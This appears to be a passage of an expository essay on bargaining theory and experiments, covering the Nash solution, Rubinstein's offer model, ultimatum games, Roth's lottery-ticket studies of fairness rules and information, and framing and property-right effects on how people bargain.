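# Modelling human bargaining beyond simple goal-pursuing agents

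## The bargainer as a utility maximiser

People bargain when they could all gain from a deal, disagree about its terms, and cannot impose terms on one another. Suppose the seller of a second-hand bicycle would rather keep it than take less than $100, and the buyer would rather walk away than pay more than $200. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale, but they have to agree on one. If they are strangers who met through an advertisement, the seller will probably ask for close to $200, the buyer will probably offer close to $100, and they will haggle.

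Now suppose the same two people are old friends. The bicycle and the two limits are the same, but the seller might name $120 at once and feel awkward about asking for more, or the buyer might insist on paying whatever the seller originally paid. Some friends would refuse to haggle at all.

The contrast raises the questions of whether the rules people follow and the goals they pursue in a negotiation change with the social situation, and what kind of model can capture such changes. The answers are useful to anyone who builds an AI agent to negotiate for a person, because the design has to include some assumptions about how people bargain.

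A rule here is a standard for what to propose or accept, such as "split the difference" or "charge a friend what you paid". A goal is what a party is trying to bring about, such as a low price, a quick sale or a friend who does not feel cheated. A social condition is a feature of the situation other than the payoffs, such as who the parties are to each other or what they know about each other. Rules and goals can change separately. A buyer who only wants to pay as little as possible may switch rules, citing the going price to a stranger and old favours to a friend. Another buyer may use the same rule for different goals, splitting the difference with the stranger to get the haggling over and with the friend to be fair. Both buyers might pay $150 every time, so an observer could not tell from the price alone whether the rule or the goal had changed.

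### The bargaining problem

The standard model starts from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which considers two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, where neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Nash's examples were trade between two nations, a single seller facing a single buyer, and an employer facing a union. He explicitly idealised the problem by assuming that both parties are highly rational, can accurately compare their own desires for different things, are equally skilled at bargaining, and have full knowledge of each other's tastes. The strangers with the bicycle fail the last condition because neither knows the other's limit.

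In the method that Kıbrıs (2008) describes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, the modeller lists the possible agreements, works out what happens if the talks fail, finds out how much each party values each of these outcomes, and then keeps only the values. The resulting bargaining problem consists of a set of possible agreements, each represented by a pair of numbers, and the disagreement point, which is the pair that the parties get if they do not agree. An agreement needs the consent of both parties, so neither has to accept less than the disagreement point gives them.

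If we measure gains in dollars and list the seller's gain first, a price of $150 for the bicycle gives the pair (50, 50) and a price of $120 gives (20, 80). The disagreement point is (0, 0). The pairs include no information about the bicycle or the friendship.

### Utility and the conditions behind it

Dollars stand in for utilities in the model. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Bargainers also have to weigh chances, such as an agreement to toss a coin, so ranking the outcomes is not enough. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this by measuring how strongly a person prefers something by the gambles they would take to get it.

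The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the idea with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If this person is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. That is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

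EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

A utility maximiser is a modelled person who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this description fits a person's preferences among lotteries exactly when those preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
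- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the person faces a lottery that yields B (or A) with some probability and the same third thing otherwise.

The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a dollar for A can end up with A again, a dollar poorer. Most people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill despite a tiny risk of being killed, which supports continuity even in a case where it looks wrong, with death as the worst outcome and only $10 to gain. Completeness is more doubtful when the options are very different. It is not obvious that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

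Independence is the condition people are best known for breaking. In a choice that the French economist Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so no set of utilities fits both preferences. People thus depart from the model even when they choose alone.

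Utilities have no natural zero or unit. If all of one person's utilities are doubled, they still describe the same preferences, and we can't say that one party gained more utility than the other without some further assumption. A theory of bargaining built on utilities has to give the same answer whatever units the modeller picks.

### The Nash solution

The Nash solution meets that demand. It is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' utility gains over disagreement,

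(u₁ − n₁) × (u₂ − n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the utilities of no agreement, and where neither party does worse than that. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product and leaves the winner where it was.

Nash set down properties that a reasonable outcome should have and showed that only maximising the product satisfies them all. Kıbrıs's version has four. The outcome is efficient, meaning that no other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other. If the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties gain equally. The units used to measure each party's utility do not affect the outcome. And if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they still choose it when some of the other agreements are removed.

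To prove this, we can choose units so that disagreement gives (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product of utilities gives (1, 1). No available pair of utilities can then add up to more than 2. If one did, some weighted coin toss between that pair and (1, 1) would give expected utilities with a product above 1, but we chose (1, 1) because it has the largest product. The available set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose outer edge is the line where the two utilities add up to 2. In the larger set, efficiency and symmetry leave (1, 1) as the only possible solution. By the last of the four properties, removing the extra agreements doesn't change that solution.

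Suppose two parties have $100 to split and get nothing if they disagree. Ann's utility for x dollars is x. Ben's utility is the square root of his money, so an extra dollar means less to him the more he already has. He would be indifferent between a certain $25 and a coin toss for $100, since each gives him a utility of 5. Economists say that he is risk-averse. If Ann gets x, the product to maximise is

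x × √(100 − x).

An even split gives a product of 50 × 7.07, or about 354. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(100 − x) = x, so Ann gets about $66.67 and Ben about $33.33, with a product of about 385. Starting from the even split, moving one dollar from Ben to Ann raises her utility by 2% and lowers his by only about 1%, so the product grows. Further transfers keep increasing it until her percentage gain equals his percentage loss.

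If both had utility equal to their money, or both had Ben's square-root utility, each would get $50. The more risk-averse bargainer gets less, which Kıbrıs notes is a general feature of the Nash solution. Ben's lower share does not depend on need, desert or what Ann thinks of him.

A common extension drops the symmetry condition and gives each party a weight for bargaining power, which becomes an exponent in the product. The weights can also be used for social factors, such as a lower weight for a seller who is dealing with a friend, but they help explain the outcome only if something other than the observed split determines them. When two parties divide $100 and value money in proportion to its amount, a party with a weight of 0.7 gets $70, one with a weight of 0.6 gets $60, and so on, so some weight fits every possible split.

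Scholars also differ on what the Nash solution is for. Kıbrıs reads Nash as describing real negotiations, with the solution to be judged by how well it fits them, and adds that others use the same formula to advise an arbitrator. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, finds Nash unclear on the point. Experiments on how people bargain can test the solution as a description, but an arbitrator could still recommend it to people who never reach it by themselves.

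### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's model contains a set of possible agreements and a result, but no offers. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling itself. Two parties take turns to propose a division of a sum, and the first acceptance ends the game. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the sum by d, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the parties are more patient.

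Let v be the share that a party can secure when it is their turn to propose. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and secures v then, which is worth d × v now. The current proposer has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more. So v = 1 − d × v, which gives

v = 1/(1 + d)

for the first mover and d/(1 + d) for the other. With d at 0.9, the first mover takes $52.63 of $100. As d approaches 1 the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches $50 each.

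Unequal patience matters much more than the order of moves. Crawford gives the first mover's share in that case as (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). A first mover with a d of 0.9 who faces someone with a d of 0.8 gets about $71; if the two numbers are swapped, the first mover gets about $36. In every case the parties agree on the first offer, because each can work out in advance what would follow a refusal. As equally patient parties come to mind waiting less, Rubinstein's result approaches the Nash solution. Crawford calls this "a remarkable coincidence", since Nash and Rubinstein had such different starting points. This agreement is one reason economists have trusted both results.

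The ultimatum game reduces this bargaining to one round. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer, and if they reject it, both get nothing. If both players care only about their own money, we can predict the outcome by reasoning backwards. The responder will accept any positive amount, since the alternative is zero. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible, so if they are splitting $100 in whole dollars, the responder gets at most $1. This is consistent with Rubinstein's formula, which gives the first mover the whole sum when a refused sum is worth nothing in the next round (d = 0).

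People do not play the ultimatum game this way. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) later pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers.

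### Self-interest is a separate assumption

People may still be utility maximisers despite those figures. The prediction assumed both that players maximise utility and that each player's utility depends only on that player's own money, and the evidence counts only against the combination. A responder who turns down $10 out of $100 may prefer both players getting nothing to a split of $10 for the responder and $90 for the proposer, and that preference can satisfy all four conditions on lotteries. None of the conditions refers to money or restricts whose welfare a person may care about.

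Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, observe that economists tend to apply a narrower assumption of rationality than the one they state. Under the broad version, people pursue goals and do the best they can by their own preferences. The narrow version also assumes that those preferences come from outside the model and concern only the person's own material well-being. Game theory can drop the assumption of self-interest without modification. The consequence of a game can be a sum of money, winning or feeling guilt (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*), and the theory uses only the players' evaluations of it. Economists have accordingly written utility functions that include fairness. However, a theory that allows any preference may be able to describe any behaviour.

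### Three assumptions

Even when it doesn't treat people as selfish, the standard approach assumes that only utilities matter to the outcome, that goals are set before bargaining starts and don't change, and that people behave the same way in any two situations with the same payoffs.

Nash says that once the modeller has plotted the available utilities, the graph is "a complete representation of the essential features of the situation". In one of his examples, Bill and Jack barter a book, a whip, a pen, a knife and other small goods. Bill ends up 12 units better off and Jack 5, for a product of 60, the highest that any swap can reach. The solution takes no account of whether they are brothers or have just met. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union negotiates a tariff with a country that wants to join. When he gives the Union a utility that is linear in the tariff and the candidate a square-root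 utility, the solution is a tariff of one third, by the same arithmetic that gave Ben a third of the $100. Economists call this reliance on utilities alone welfarism, and some criticise it. De Clippel (2009) points out in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* that most other branches of economics do not work with utilities alone. The assumption fails if, for example, two people with the same utilities for money split $100 evenly when they find it in the street and unevenly when one of them earned it.

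A bargainer with fixed goals can still learn. A buyer who notices a crack in the bicycle's frame will offer less, even though his goals haven't changed. But the assumption of fixed goals excludes a buyer who comes for a bargain, hears an insulting price, and from then on wants to see the seller lose. The theory also doesn't explain where goals come from. A modeller can specify that the seller cares less about profit when dealing with a friend, and the Nash solution will then give a lower price, but the modeller has to know beforehand how friendship affects the seller.

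The claim about equal payoffs extends beyond Nash's model. In Rubinstein's model, the outcome depends on who moves first as well as on the utilities of the possible agreements. But two games with the same moves, information and payoffs still have the same solution, whatever the moves are called and whoever is playing. Crawford notes that one could construct a game theory in which other factors matter, but that convention rules this out. So if friends and strangers bargaining over the bicycle have the same utilities for every price and follow the same bargaining procedure, they should strike the same bargain.

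A defender of the standard model can reply that the two bargains never have the same utilities, because $150 from a friend is a different outcome from $150 from a stranger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome makes a similar move about choice in general, arguing that if the context affects how a person sees an option, it belongs in the description of that option. The reply is fair, but if the modeller may redescribe the outcomes after seeing the price, no pair of bargains could count against the claim. Utilities are not observable, as Crawford says of bargaining experiments, so a real test has to determine the payoffs independently of how the bargaining turned out.

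## Fairness rules that depend on what bargainers know

In 1975 Nydegger and Owen tried to fix the payoffs in advance by using small sums of money. They asked ten pairs of undergraduates to divide 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. The Nash solution gives each player 30 chips, for earnings of 30 and 60 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the player with the one-cent chips and 20 to the other, so both earned 40 cents. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, take this as evidence that bargainers compare their earnings in money, which the Nash solution does not allow for. But the test assumes that everyone's utility equals their money. According to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, game theorists found that unpersuasive, because Nash's theory represents every difference between people through their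 utilities.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided the problem by having people bargain over chances of winning a prize. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning their own cash prize. The two prizes can differ. A player with 40 tickets has a 40% chance of winning their prize and otherwise gets nothing. If the players do not agree before time runs out, both get nothing.

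Each player either wins a prize or doesn't, so we can give winning a utility of 1 and not winning a utility of 0. A player with 40 tickets then has an expected utility of 0.4, regardless of the size of the prize or how much the player dislikes risk. Ben, whose square-root utility left him with a third of the $100, would not have that disadvantage here. Attitudes to risk matter only when there is an intermediate outcome to compare with a gamble.

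Suppose the prizes are $5 and $20, and the player with the $5 prize gets a share x of the tickets. The Nash solution maximises x(1 − x), so x is one half. If we count in dollars, the product is 5x × 20(1 − x), which is 100 times as large for every x, so it is still highest at one half. Nash's theory therefore predicts 50 tickets each for any pair of prizes. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, adds that the players know each other's utilities once they know the tickets, so under this theory, also knowing each other's prizes should make no difference.

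A player could defend either of two divisions by citing a fairness rule, which is a principle for dividing something that a bargainer can give as a reason. Equal chances means 50 tickets each, worth $2.50 on average to one player and $10 to the other. Equal expected money requires

5x = 20(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.8. The $5 player gets 80 tickets, the $20 player gets 20, and each can expect $4.

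Players in the 1979 experiment sat at separate computer terminals and could send each other anonymous messages. Some knew both prizes and others knew only their own. When both prizes were $1 and there was no limit on either player's share, the players always split the tickets equally. When the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75, giving 75 tickets to the player with the smaller prize and 25 to the other would give them equal expected money. Players who knew only their own prizes still divided the tickets almost evenly, with an average gap of 2.5 tickets. When both knew both prizes, the player with the $1.25 prize got 34.6 more tickets than the other on average, or roughly 67 to 33. Roth reports that these bargains clustered around 50-50 and around equal expected money, so few were close to the average.

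Knowing the other player's prize changed the bargain, even though it would not change either player's utility for tickets if each cared only about their own winnings.

Game theory might still explain the difference between the two groups if messages count as moves. A player who knows both prizes can send messages that an uninformed player cannot, such as a complaint that the other stands to win three times as much, so the two groups would have been playing different games. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan (1980), in *Sociological versus strategic factors in bargaining*, tested this explanation by stating the prizes in chips. Each player knew how many chips their own prize contained and what those chips were worth in money. In one condition, players also learned how many chips the other's prize contained, but not their value. They could then say about chips everything that the earlier players could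 say about dollars. If the extra messages had caused the move away from 50-50, the player with fewer chips should have received more tickets.

That did not happen. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, report that these players divided the tickets about equally, just as players did who knew nothing about the other's prize. The shift came back only when both also knew what the chips were worth. (A survey by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, describes the chip players as tending to equalise expected chips, but Roth was one of the experimenters, and both his account and Crawford's put the agreements near 50-50.)

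Nash's solution can fail even when players cannot compare money. In their 1982 experiment, Roth and Malouf had pairs divide chips, and in some games each chip given to one player left two fewer for the other. If players value such small sums in proportion to their amount, the Nash solution is 75 chips to 37.5. Players who knew only what their own chips were worth instead roughly equalised the number of chips, which both could count, settling close to 50 each with average gaps of 2 to 7 chips.

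### Who knows both prizes

In these ticket games, either both players knew the two prizes or neither did. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested four conditions with prizes of $20 and $5: neither player knew the other's prize, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did. For half of the pairs, who knew what was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The experimenters produced common knowledge by stating who would learn what in instructions that both players knew to be identical. The remaining players learned only that their opponent might or might not know their prize.

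The agreements depended on what the $5 player knew. When that player knew only their own prize, agreements clustered at 50-50, even if the $20 player knew both. When the $5 player knew both prizes, a second cluster appeared at 80 tickets for the $5 player and 20 for the other. Common knowledge mainly affected how often the talks failed, as the rates in *Nash Bargaining* show:

| Who knew both prizes | Failures with common knowledge | Failures without common knowledge |
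|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

In Roth's explanation of the 33%, the $5 player asks for most of the tickets because the other player's prize is so much larger. The $20 player has only the $5 player's word about the smaller prize and may honestly doubt it. But the $5 player does not know that the $20 player lacks this information, and cannot tell whether the doubt is honest or a bargaining ploy.

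Among pairs without common knowledge, pressing for equal money got informed $5 players better terms when they reached agreement, but they also failed to agree more often, which cancelled out the gain. On average they earned the same as uninformed $5 players, so neither group would have profited from behaving like the other. Roth takes this as a sign that the players were weighing the risks sensibly, even though existing theory had not predicted their behaviour.

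### How a fairness rule can settle a bargain

Roth and Crawford explain the results by treating the fairness rules as focal points, which are outcomes that bargainers converge on because those outcomes stand out to both sides.

The players' preferences don't determine how they will divide the 100 tickets. Suppose each player insists on some number of tickets, and both get what they insist on if the two numbers add up to no more than 100. If one player insists on 63, the other's best reply is to insist on 37, and the best reply to 37 is 63. The same is true of every way of dividing the tickets, so wanting more tickets gives neither player a reason to settle on one division rather than another.

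Each player therefore has to guess what the other will accept, while the other does the same. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), thought that most bargaining works this way. In almost any settlement, either party would have got more by holding out if they could have counted on the other to give way.

When both players recognise a division as special, they can stop guessing, because each can expect the other to hold out for that much and no more. A division can stand out because it gives the players equal chances or equal expected money, but they have no such reason to single out 63 to 37.

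But players can use a fairness rule only if they can work out what it requires. A $5 player who does not know the other's prize cannot ask for equal expected money, and the $20 player has no reason to mention it. Crawford reports that when everyone knew that only the $20 player was informed, the $20 players usually refused to reveal their prize. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them still settled for 50-50.

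The other side also has to find the rule persuasive. Players could easily have worked out how to equalise expected chips, but chips meant nothing to them outside the laboratory. Crawford summarises the experiments with a ranking in which players equalised money if they had the information to do so, otherwise tickets, and chips only as a last resort. The ranking fits the experiments well, but he drew it from those same experiments, and it does not predict where a new commodity would rank.

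When two rules are available, each player can back a different one, which may explain why informed players so often failed to agree. Suppose the $5 player asks for either 80 tickets or 50, and the $20 player asks for either 50 or 20. They fail to agree only if the $5 player asks for 80 and the $20 player asks for 50. Let q be the chance that the $20 player asks for 50. Asking for 80 gives the $5 player 80(1 − q) tickets on average, and asking for 50 gives 50 for certain, so the $5 player is indifferent when q is 3/8. By the same reasoning, the $20 player is indifferent when the $5 player asks for 80 with a chance of 3/5. If both players randomise at these rates, they fail to agree 3/8 × 3/5 = 22.5% of the time. When both players knew the prizes, the observed failure rates were 17% and 26%. Roth proposed a model of this type in 1985, but Crawford notes that a larger, later experiment showed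 it does not fully explain how the failure rate varies between situations.

If expectations decide the outcome, changing expectations alone should change it. Roth and Schoumaker tested this with prizes of $40 and $10, for which equal expected money gives the $40 player 20 tickets. Participants first played 15 rounds against computer programs that they believed were people. The programs pushed one group towards equal expected money and another towards equal chances, while a third group played among themselves. All three groups then played ten rounds against other members of their own group, and each player could see how the opponent had behaved in some of the earlier rounds. In the agreements they reached, the $40 players averaged 27.3 tickets in the group trained on equal money, 49.7 in the group trained on equal chances and 43.2 in the untrained group. The differences did not fade over the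 ten rounds. Each group had only ten people, but different bargains were stable in the three groups even though they had the same prizes, information and rules of play.

A dislike of unequal earnings could also produce the 67 to 33 split, and Isoni and colleagues warn that experiments of this kind cannot easily separate such a preference from the pull of a focal point. But the behaviour of informed $20 players who faced uninformed opponents is hard to explain this way. Players who minded earning four times as much as their opponents would have offered them more than half of the tickets even while they were uninformed. Most of the informed $20 players kept quiet and took 50. This is consistent with wanting as many tickets as possible throughout, and switching to a different bargaining rule when the other side's knowledge changed.

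### Backing the rule that pays

If the outcome depends on which fairness rule both sides accept, each side has a reason to promote the rule that gives it more. The $20 players did so by keeping their prize secret. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports similar behaviour by buyers. When sellers did not know what the goods were worth to the buyer, buyers who valued them highly made lower offers, as if they valued them less. These buyers said they expected uninformed sellers to accept, and the sellers did. Sellers with high costs were also more willing to accept a poor offer when the buyer did not know those costs and so could not have known the offer was unfair.

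People can also favour the convenient rule without intending to deceive. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs read the testimony from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and then tried to settle it, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. Each also guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus for a close guess. The original plaintiff had sued for $100,000, and the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants'. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the testimony, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterwards. Since the bonus rewarded accuracy and the later bargaining was the same, people's roles seem to have affected what they noticed and believed as they read. The article also reports that teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania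 chose different districts as comparable to their own when arguing about pay, and that the districts the unions chose had higher salaries.

People can also appeal to rules based on earlier contributions and claims. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mehta and co-authors in which two players each received four cards, and the four aces among them were worth £10 if the players pooled them. Any single ace was worthless, so a player with three aces had no more bargaining power than a player with one. When each had two aces, 95% of players asked for £5. With an uneven deal, only about half did. Of the players with one ace, 33% asked for just £2.50, in proportion to their cards. Only 12% of the players with three aces asked for the matching £7.50, and 24% asked for £6. The players with three aces were more hesitant to apply the proportional rule than the players with one, even though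 it favoured them, so people were not simply backing the most profitable rule.

Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, studied bargainers who had earned claims to a sum that then shrank, so the claims added up to more than was available. The old claims had no force under the rules of the new bargain and play no part in the Nash solution, but they still influenced opening offers, concessions, how long the talks lasted and whether they succeeded.

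### When equality costs money

In the ticket game with prizes of $5 and $20, choosing equal expected money over equal chances lowers the two players' combined expected winnings from $12.50 to $8. The ticket results thus leave open how much people will give up to be equal.

Bargainers will not usually waste money to make their shares equal. In one of the games in Roth and Malouf's 1982 article, one player could get up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and neither player's tickets reduced the other's. Equal shares would have wasted 30 tickets. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60 and 30, and one chose 30 each.

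Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, looked at choices in between. Each of their 112 participants went through 22 bargaining situations with changing partners. In each, a pair had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three contracts, and earned nothing if they failed. The contracts varied between situations. Suppose one contract pays both players 40. If the alternative pays 50 and 80, the equal contract is inefficient, because both players would earn more from the alternative. If the alternative pays 30 and 80, the equal contract is efficient but gives the pair less in total, and choosing the alternative means one player loses 10 so that the other can gain 40.

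Almost all pairs chose the equal contract when it also gave the highest total, and they strongly tended to avoid it when it was inefficient. Between these cases, the share of pairs choosing it declined gradually as its total fell, and in some situations more than half chose an unequal contract. Pairs also chose the equal contract less often when the larger payment in the unequal contracts was higher, even though this made those contracts more unequal. Pairs thus seem to treat equality as one reason among several, and to give it up when it means forgoing enough money.

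When two unequal contracts mirrored each other, so that each player would earn more than the other in one of them, many pairs played rock-paper-scissors over the chat to choose between them. This was another way to be fair, because it gave both players an equal chance of the higher earnings rather than equal earnings. Almost all the losers accepted the result, though nothing bound them to it. Pairs hardly ever used the game when only one unequal contract was on offer, presumably because there was no second contract that favoured the other player.

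The experiment also contradicts one of the four properties that lead to the Nash solution, which is that an agreement chosen from a large set should still be chosen when other agreements are removed. More pairs settled on the equal contract when it lay between two opposed unequal contracts than when there was only one unequal contract. With two, the equal contract was also a compromise, so removing an unequal contract that neither bargainer would have picked took away a reason to choose the equal one. Nydegger and Owen found no such effect in 1975 when they barred one player from getting more than 60 cents of a dollar, but Galeotti and colleagues point out that this was a weak test, since an even split was both equal and gave the pair as much in total as any other split.

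### Splitting the difference

People who bargain over a used car or a bicycle seldom know what the other side stands to gain, so they cannot split the gains equally, but they do know what each side has offered. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues) examined offers in seven settings: used cars, insurance injury claims, a television game show, auto rickshaw rides, housing, international trade tariffs and online retail. In all of them, bargainers favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus and co-authors, 2020) found the same preference in bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings, both in the offers people made and in those they accepted.

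If the bicycle's seller asks for $200 and the buyer offers $120, splitting the difference gives $160. If the buyer offers $100 instead, it gives $150. Either party can therefore shift the result by changing their stated price, and the rule divides the gains equally only when both parties' stated prices are equally far from their real limits. The rule needs no private information, which may be why people use it in such different settings.

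It is harder to say whether fairness explains why bargainers split the difference. Keniston and colleagues show that splitting the difference can arise as an equilibrium between bargainers who do not know each other's valuations, though it is one of many equilibria. A buyer might split the difference because it seems fair or because they expect the seller to refuse anything less, and the offers would look the same in either case. The ticket experiments could hold the players' utilities constant and vary what they knew, but researchers cannot observe the utilities of a rickshaw driver and a passenger.

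## How relationships, labels and culture change bargaining

The ticket experiments varied what bargainers knew about each other. Other researchers have kept the sums of money the same and varied the game's name, how a player got the right to make the offer, whether the offer came from a person, how close the two parties were, or the society they lived in. Behaviour usually shifted, but the same shift can have several causes.

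Suppose the bicycle's seller asks a stranger for $180 and a friend for $120. The seller may be following a different rule or pursuing a different goal with the friend, or may believe the friend would walk away from a higher price. An experimenter can test for that belief by taking away the buyer's right to refuse. If the seller still charges the friend less, fear of refusal does not explain the lower price.

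Telling a new rule from a new goal is harder. If friends share a rule, the buyer should also regard $120 as the right price. If the seller wants her friend to have more money, she should also be more generous to that friend when nothing is for sale.

### The name of the game

The best-known experiment on labels used a prisoner's dilemma, which is a game of cooperation rather than bargaining. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had pairs play seven rounds of either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game", which had the same payoffs. People who knew the players predicted their choices beforehand and greatly underestimated the effect of the name. The players' reputations did not predict who would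 cooperate.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews eleven such studies and reports that cooperation among the 48 American students in that study was 34.6 percentage points higher under the community label. Later results are weaker and less consistent. Among the other studies that compared a community label with one from finance, cooperation was 18.5 points higher under the community label in one with 448 people and 10.7 points higher in one with 204. It was 0.5 and 8.9 points lower in two smaller studies, with 93 and 52 people. None of the studies that compared a label with no label found a significant effect. The two largest comparisons suggest that choosing a community label over a finance label changes cooperation by 10 to 20 points in pairs, but the evidence for larger groups is poorer.

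The review also reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. Players in groups of four each had 20 points and could contribute any number of them to a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and shared it equally, so players got back only 0.4 points for each point they put in. The label made no difference when people played once, but over ten rounds with changing partners, they contributed more under the community label than under the Wall Street one.

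### Do labels change beliefs or goals?

A label could make people care more about cooperating, or it could make them expect more cooperation from others. To see how these come apart, suppose both players earn $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, while someone who defects against a cooperator earns $4 and leaves the other with nothing. Let p be the chance, in one player's opinion, that the other will cooperate. Let g be what she would pay, in dollars, to avoid having let down someone who cooperated. Cooperating earns her 3p on average. Defecting is worth

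4p + (1 − p) − gp,

so she cooperates when gp is greater than 1. If g is 2, she will cooperate as long as she thinks the other player is more likely than not to do the same. A label can persuade her to cooperate by raising p from 0.4 to 0.6. If p is already 0.6, a label can also do it by raising g from 0.8 to 2.

If she instead moves second, after seeing what the other player did, p is either 1 or 0 and she no longer has to guess. A label that changed only her guess would then have no effect, but one that raised g from 0.8 to 2 would still lead her to return cooperation she would otherwise have exploited.

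Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, ran this test with a Community Game and a Stock Market Game. The community label increased cooperation when both players chose at the same time. This effect disappeared when they took turns or when only one of them controlled her own action, which counts against the idea that the word "community" creates a desire to cooperate. Ellingsen and colleagues think labels help people coordinate, which would make them similar to the focal points in the ticket game.

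Other experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say, so the divider does not have to predict what the other will do. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues varied the labels in this game in *Do People Care about Social Context?* (2011) and found that they hardly affected giving. The Zurich players also stated how much they would pay in for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group, and the label did not change the pattern of their answers.

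*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found the reverse of the usual effect, with higher contributions under the name Wall Street. That difference also disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from changing the order of moves, since people who intend to cooperate may therefore expect more cooperation from others. But it suggests that the same name can raise expectations in one setting and lower them in another.

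One result from Zurich fits less well. Before the group games, the experimenters measured how much each person cared about other people's earnings. In the repeated game, this measure was most closely associated with contributions under the community label, while players under the Wall Street label seemed to disregard their concern for others. The finding needs repeating because there were only 48 people per label. If it holds, a label can affect whether people treat their concern for others as relevant, which is closer to a change of rule than a change in what they care about.

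### Earned roles and market prices

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer found a much larger effect in face-to-face bargaining. In their 1982 experiment, two people had $14 to divide, and a random draw made one of them the controller, who could take $12 without the other's agreement. For people who value money in proportion to its amount, the Nash solution gives the controller the $12 plus half of the remaining $2, or $13. All 12 pairs divided the $14 evenly, so every controller accepted $5 less than they could have taken alone. The Nash solution rules this out for anyone who cares only about their own money.

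In 1985 Hoffman and Spitzer had people compete for the role of controller and told the winners they had earned it. Only 4 of 22 pairs then split the money evenly, and the controllers took $12.52 on average.

*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) extended this to anonymous ultimatum games over $10. The basic instructions described the money as provisionally belonging to the pair and did not explain how the experimenters had chosen the proposers. In one variation, twelve people answered ten questions on current events, and the six highest scorers earned the right to propose. In another, the proposer became a seller who named a price, and the responder became a buyer who could accept or refuse it. A price of $8 gave the seller $8 and the buyer $2, the same split as an offer of $2 in the basic game.

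More than 85% of proposers offered $4 or more in the basic game, compared with fewer than 45% when the game included both the quiz and the market wording. Either change alone lowered offers significantly (p = 0.04 for the quiz and 0.03 for the market wording), but adding the second change did not reliably lower them further. The quiz also gave the proposer's role to people who knew more about current events, so part of its effect could be due to who became proposers.

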